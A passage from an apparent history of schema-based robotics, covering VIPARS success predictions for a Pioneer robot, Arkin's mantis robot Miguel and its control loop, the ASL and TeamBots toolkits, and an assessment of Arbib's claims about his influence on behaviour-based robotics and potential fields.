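The group compared its predictions with runs of a Pioneer 3-AT, a four-wheeled research robot. In the first of two missions the group published in 2015, the robot drove up a ramp, into a building and along a hallway about 40 metres long to reach a room. Its obstacle avoidance was switched off, and it estimated its position only from its own movements. VIPARS calculated a chance of success for each of five waypoints, and multiplying these gave an overall chance of 72%. The robot succeeded in 28 of 40 runs, or 70%.

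With 28 successes in 40 runs, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 55% to 82%. More impressively, VIPARS gave the third waypoint the lowest chance of success, 81%, and the real robot failed most often there, usually by getting stuck at a corner. However, the model contained no walls, so it predicted the location without representing the usual cause of failure there.

The second mission did include walls. The robot had 60 seconds to wander around a room of about 10 by 12 metres and find, with its camera, a red bucket that stood for a biohazard. VIPARS predicted an 85% success rate, and the robot succeeded in 88 of 106 runs (83%).

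Lyons and colleagues then tested a mission in which two robots took turns advancing through a building, each waiting for a message from the other before moving. One to three trash cans stood along the route, and the model specified only where they might be. VIPARS predicted that both robots would certainly finish within 2 metres of their goals and that they would certainly not both finish within half a metre. Over 100 runs, the predictions of certain success or failure were wrong by no more than about one percentage point. The errors were much larger between those extremes, in what the group calls the Uncertain region.

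The largest reported gap between predicted and actual success rates came from another pair of missions, with 50 runs each, in which the robot located itself by comparing laser readings with a map. For one mission with a 415-second time limit, VIPARS predicted an 18% chance of success, but the robot succeeded in 76% of runs. This is probably because most runs take nearly the same time, so a small error in the predicted duration greatly changes the predicted chance of finishing before the limit.

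Lyons and colleagues advise operators to avoid criteria in the Uncertain region. This advice is sensible, but it makes the guarantee less useful than a reliable probability. An operator can trust VIPARS to identify safe and hopeless criteria, but should be wary of a figure such as 40%. The predictions of 72% and 85% for the first two missions were also in the middle range, and their accuracy does not show that other predictions in that range will be as accurate.

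### What the guarantee depends on

VIPARS's predictions can be only as accurate as the models they rely on. The group measured how far the Pioneer strayed from its commands over a range of distances and turns, and used the measurements in VIPARS. A different robot or floor would require new measurements. The group proposed a library of ready-made models so that operators would not have to build their own, but by 2015 it had developed only the models it needed for its tests.

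The model of the two-robot mission left out delayed and lost messages. It treated each robot as an obstacle to the other but could not represent one pushing the other. VIPARS also limits how many bell curves it keeps, because their number would otherwise grow exponentially with each step. In the later tests it kept at most ten and discarded those with the lowest weights, which may explain some of the errors.

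Small details of the surroundings can reverse a prediction. For one of the map-based missions, VIPARS predicted that a robot relying only on wheel measurements would fail on every run because of collisions. When the group moved the final waypoints by 15 centimetres, VIPARS predicted success. An operator could use that result to remove the localization software and run a simpler robot. However, the group had not tested this version on a physical robot, and a wall 15 centimetres out of place in the model could make the prediction wrong.

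## Later schema-based robots and Arbib's view of the lineage

In the late 1990s Arkin took another animal, the praying mantis, as his model. *Behavioral models of the praying mantis as a basis for robotic behavior* (Arkin, Ali and colleagues, 2000) describes a six-legged robot, Miguel, that hunts, courts and hides according to a schema model of the mantis.

Arkin worked on the project with two of Arbib's collaborators. Francisco Cervantes-Pérez earned his doctorate at UMass in 1985 and published models of frogs and toads with Arbib. Alfredo Weitzenfeld earned his at the University of Southern California and wrote neural simulation software with Arbib. By the time of the mantis work, both were at the same institute in Mexico City.

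Arkin and his co-authors called their aim "ecological robotics". They wanted to design a robot together with its relationship to its surroundings, so that it would find a niche as an animal does. One way to do this was to use models from people who study animal behaviour.

### The mantis model

Cervantes-Pérez had published the underlying model in 1989, in the book that also contains Arkin's *Neuroscience in Motion*. In this model, a perceptual schema for moving objects activates three more specific schemas, for prey, predators and mates. Each drives its own behaviour, and the three behaviours inhibit one another so that one wins. Stationary objects drive a separate behaviour, chantlitaxia, the search for a suitable place to live. Young mantises look for low bushes, and adults look for trees.

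The animal's condition also affects which behaviour wins. Arkin and colleagues cite an experiment in which toads fed at seven in the evening showed little interest in dummy prey at nine the next morning, but attacked it often at noon. In the robot, three numbers represent hunger, sex-drive and fear.

A real mantis has a wider range of responses than the robot Miguel. The mantis grasps prey that comes within reach. When something large flies close, it may duck, or rear up and spread its wings and forearms to look bigger. Miguel could only walk, turn and stop, so it responded to a predator by freezing.

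### How Miguel chose what to do

Miguel had a colour camera at the front and two whiskers that detected contact. The group replaced the model's movement detection with colour detection. Green objects represented predators, purple ones mates, and orange ones prey, except that orange objects at least twice as tall as they were wide represented hiding places.

Ali and Arkin, in *Implementing Schema-theoretic Models of Animal Behavior in Robotic Systems*, print the control program, which is short enough to follow in full. It repeats four steps:

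1. Add 2 to hunger and 1 to sex-drive. Set fear to 10,000 if a predator is in view and to 0 if not.
2. Reset hunger to 0 if the robot has reached prey, and sex-drive to 0 if it has reached a mate. The robot counts as having reached an object when the bottom of the coloured patch is in the lowest 5% of the image.
3. Let each behaviour propose a command. Three of them propose a direction towards the largest patch of their own kind, and the predator behaviour proposes stopping.
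4. Find the largest of the three numbers whose matching object is in view, and send that behaviour's command. If no prey, mate or predator is in view, head for a hiding place if there is one.

If hunger is 568, sex-drive is 343, and prey and a mate are in view but no predator is present, Miguel walks towards the prey. If someone takes the prey away, Miguel turns to the mate.

Fear usually outweighs hunger and sex-drive. But hunger reaches 10,000 after 5,000 rounds without a meal, and from then on the robot walks towards prey even when a predator is in plain sight. Sex-drive takes twice as long to reach that level.

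The winning command then enters three layers borrowed from Jonathan Connell's earlier "colony" architecture. By default, the robot walks forward. Each winning command overrides this for one second, and a touch on a whisker overrides everything else, making the robot back up and turn aside.

Miguel therefore picks one command and discards the rest, although the article presents it within AuRA, which usually adds vectors. This suits a mantis, because a compromise between a meal and a mate may lead to neither, much as the frog with two flies sometimes snaps at the space between them. Arkin and colleagues wrote that the animal model should determine how a robot combines its schemas' outputs. By 2000, then, Arkin treated the vector sum as one option among several.

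### Miguel among the coloured boxes

The tests took place in Arkin's laboratory, where coloured boxes represented the other animals. Cables supplied power, but the robot did all the computing on board.

One run began with boxes representing a predator (green), prey (orange) and a mate (purple) all in view, and Miguel stood still. When someone removed the green box, the robot walked to the orange one and touched it with a whisker, which made it back away. Its hunger was now zero, so it turned and walked to the purple box. It froze again when the green box came back. In other trials, the group left a predator and prey in view until hunger exceeded fear, and the robot set off towards the prey, as expected from its program.

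Its main weakness was that it had no memory for places. If it bumped into something on the way to its prey, it backed up, turned and walked on a little. If the prey was then out of view, it gave up the hunt. Collett's toads did better, since they still turned towards worms that he hid after they set off.

Arkin and colleagues describe individual runs and don't report how often Miguel failed. The runs show that the rules work on a walking machine with a live camera. They provide very little evidence about mantises, because the group chose the growth rates of hunger and sex-drive arbitrarily and never compared the robot's choices with those of real insects. A useful comparison might be how long a starved mantis holds back from food when a predator is near, but the robot's delay would be arbitrary because it depends on those rates.

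The hiding place is also only a rough stand-in for the habitat that a mantis looks for. Miguel goes there only when it has nothing else to react to, never to escape. An earlier study had suggested that the link between what a mantis sees and how it moves changes with age, but the robot's program leaves this out. Ali and Arkin accurately call their work a "partial implementation". The group hoped that it would lead biologists to refine the model, as Ewert's experiments on brain-damaged toads had led Arbib to revise his.

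### Code or neurons inside a schema

The mantis model ran in simulation before it ran on Miguel. The simulator was part of MissionLab, the toolkit for drawing robot missions. MissionLab lets a designer specify the behaviours first and choose the robot and control architecture later. Designs are also nested, so a team consists of robots, each robot contains groups of behaviours, and each group contains perceptual and motor parts.

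MissionLab came from Arkin's line of work. Weitzenfeld brought two other systems, the Neural Simulation Language (NSL) and the Abstract Schema Language (ASL). NSL, which he developed with Arbib, simulates networks of neurons. The modeller specifies the layers of neurons, the connections between them, the equations for how their activity changes over time, and a numerical method for solving those equations. ASL describes schemas, which are one level above neural networks.

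In *A Neural Schema Architecture for Autonomous Robots*, Weitzenfeld, Arkin and colleagues present ASL as a general version of the schema systems that earlier groups built for particular fields, such as VISIONS for computer vision, and RS and MissionLab for robotics. An ASL schema has the same ports, instances and nesting as an RS schema.

ASL adds freedom in how a schema is implemented. A schema's description specifies its ports and what it should achieve, and the designer then decides how to achieve it. One option, "wrapping", is to link in an existing program. Another, "delegation", is to pass the job to a separate schema or a neural network, and the system can make that choice while running.

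Miguel's schema for recognising prey is ordinary code that looks for orange patches and outputs the prey's location. In the group's simulated toad, a layer of model neurons does the same job. A schema for approaching prey needs only the location, so in principle a designer could replace the code with the neurons and leave the rest of the program alone.

The simulated toad came from a model of learning that Fernando Corbacho and Arbib published in 1995. The toad starts 20 centimetres in front of a fence, with prey 10 centimetres behind the fence. The posts are 2 centimetres apart, too close for the toad to get through.

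If the fence is 10 centimetres wide, the toad heads straight for one end. If it is 20 centimetres wide, an inexperienced toad walks up to the nearest gap, bumps into the posts, backs up, sidesteps and tries another gap, until it can see the end of the fence. With experience, it learns to go round.

In the model, one layer of neurons responds to prey and another to stationary objects. Both feed a map of possible headings, from which the strongest is chosen. Each collision increases the inhibition from the fence, so the headings towards the gaps gradually weaken. The four movements (forward, backward, sidestep and turn) are ordinary MissionLab code, because a neural version would have added computation without being relevant to the behaviour under study.

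Weitzenfeld and colleagues showed this working only in simulation. They wrote that a real robot would require changes only to the links with its sensors and motors. Miguel's printed program contains no neural network, so it doesn't test this claim. In the 2000 article, Arkin and colleagues still described a tight coupling of the three systems as a goal.

### A robot dog and a Java toolkit

Arkin's group also worked on a model of the domestic dog for AIBO, Sony's entertainment robot. Arbib cited it in 2003 as an example of continuing exchange between robotics and the study of animal behaviour. He noted that the method models behaviour at the level of schemas and does not analyse the animal's brain circuits. The dog model is further from brain theory than *Rana computatrix*, which Arbib and his students often modelled down to the level of neurons.

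Tucker Balch, who had reviewed AuRA with Arkin in 1997, developed TeamBots, a collection of Java programs for controlling and simulating robots. Orebäck and Christensen (2003), in *Evaluation of Architectures for Mobile Robotics*, compared it with two other systems, Saphira and BERRA. They installed all three on the same small wheeled robot and tested each on the same task, driving to any place in an office that the operator named.

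They judged the systems against a hybrid architecture with three layers: a planner at the top, reactive behaviours at the bottom, and a middle layer that decides which behaviours run when. They wrote that people generally attribute this idea to Arkin, and found that AuRA fits it very well. TeamBots fits less well because it has no real planning layer. Clay, its package for building controllers, lets a programmer blend simple behaviours and arrange them in sequence, which covers only the lower two layers.

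TeamBots was primarily a simulation tool, and Orebäck and Christensen report that it was widely used in research and teaching. Students who learned from it would have seen blended behaviours without AuRA's planner, and would not necessarily have learned of Arbib. Orebäck and Christensen describe AuRA's "perceptual schema" without saying where the term came from.

### What Arbib has claimed

Arbib's published remarks about his influence on robotics are mostly brief. In 2003 he wrote that Arkin's work on behaviour-based robotics is "indeed rooted in schema theory". As evidence, he cited Arkin's 1989 article, which explicitly linked the robot's behaviours to the frog detour model. Arbib and colleagues repeated the phrase in their chapter for the *Springer Handbook of Robotics*, in a proof dated December 2007.

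Both times, the phrase comes after Arbib grants that several people developed such ideas independently and that the ideas reached robotics by various routes. In his view, the best known are Brooks's subsumption architecture and the work of Valentino Braitenberg, a neuroanatomist whose 1984 book *Vehicles* imagined simple machines with lifelike behaviour. So Arbib claims one route into the field, not to have founded it. His claim seems right, given how openly Arkin acknowledged his influence.

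In the chapter, Arbib and colleagues treat RS more generously, citing it as an example of how schema theory can provide a "distributed programming environment" for robots, meaning software in which many processes run at once and exchange messages. They also call it a language, although Lyons and Arbib had presented it in 1989 only as a model on which to build one.

They use the word "neurorobotics" more strictly. For them, schema theory becomes specifically relevant to neurorobotics when the schemas come from a model constrained by brain data, such as the effects of lesions or recordings from neurons. Miguel and the dog don't meet this condition, since their models describe behaviour. The simulated toad comes much closer, because its layers represent known types of cell in a toad's brain. Arkin's early robots are a borderline case, because they used a model from brain theory, but the detour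 data behind it were mostly Collett's observations of how toads walk.

Arbib (2025) returned to the subject in *Artificial intelligence meets brain theory (again)*, a commentary on a 2024 workshop about AI and neuroscience. He complained that the speakers had almost completely ignored motor control. He restated the principle that motor schemas rely on perceptual schemas to adjust their settings to the current surroundings, and called this "crucial for robotics".

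For this, Arbib cited his own article with Lyons. Arkin's stay-on-path schema, which depends on a perceptual schema for the position of the sidewalk, would have been at least as good an example, but a single citation doesn't support strong conclusions. In the same passage, Arbib says he took the name "schema" from the developmental psychologist Jean Piaget.

Arbib discusses this history at more length in an interview for IEEE.tv's *Robotics History* series. An anonymous web page, *Michael arbib biography*, reproduces jumbled passages that appear to come from the interview. The page is not reliable for his exact words, but the gist is fairly clear. He describes Brooks's work as a neat complement to what Arkin had taken from biology, and treats the two together as the start of behaviour-based robotics.

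Arbib cautions that his view of the field comes from dealing with roboticists who wanted to deal with him and were already looking for ideas from biology. He also recalls that work on robot touch and robot vision influenced his group's thinking about brains.

### Did frogs inspire potential fields?

In the Handbook chapter's boldest claim, Arbib and colleagues write that studies of frog brains and behaviour inspired the successful use of potential fields in robot navigation. This is hard to defend as a claim about robotics in general. Krogh published his potential-field method in 1984 and Khatib published his in 1986, before the detour models appeared in 1987. House had finished his dissertation on frog and toad vision in 1984, so the dates don't rule out contact, but there is no sign that either engineer got the idea from frog research. The chapter later describes Krogh and Khatib's work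 as "roughly contemporaneous" with Arkin's.

As a claim about Arkin, it is about half right, because he drew on Krogh as well as on the frog model.

The paper that Arkin wrote with Weitzenfeld lists the characteristics of schemas in robot control. It describes motor schemas as "a variant of the potential field methodology" and their use as rooted in neuroscientific and psychological theory. The frog probably mattered to Arkin most as an animal that seemed to steer by potential fields, since engineers already had equations that would make a robot do the same.
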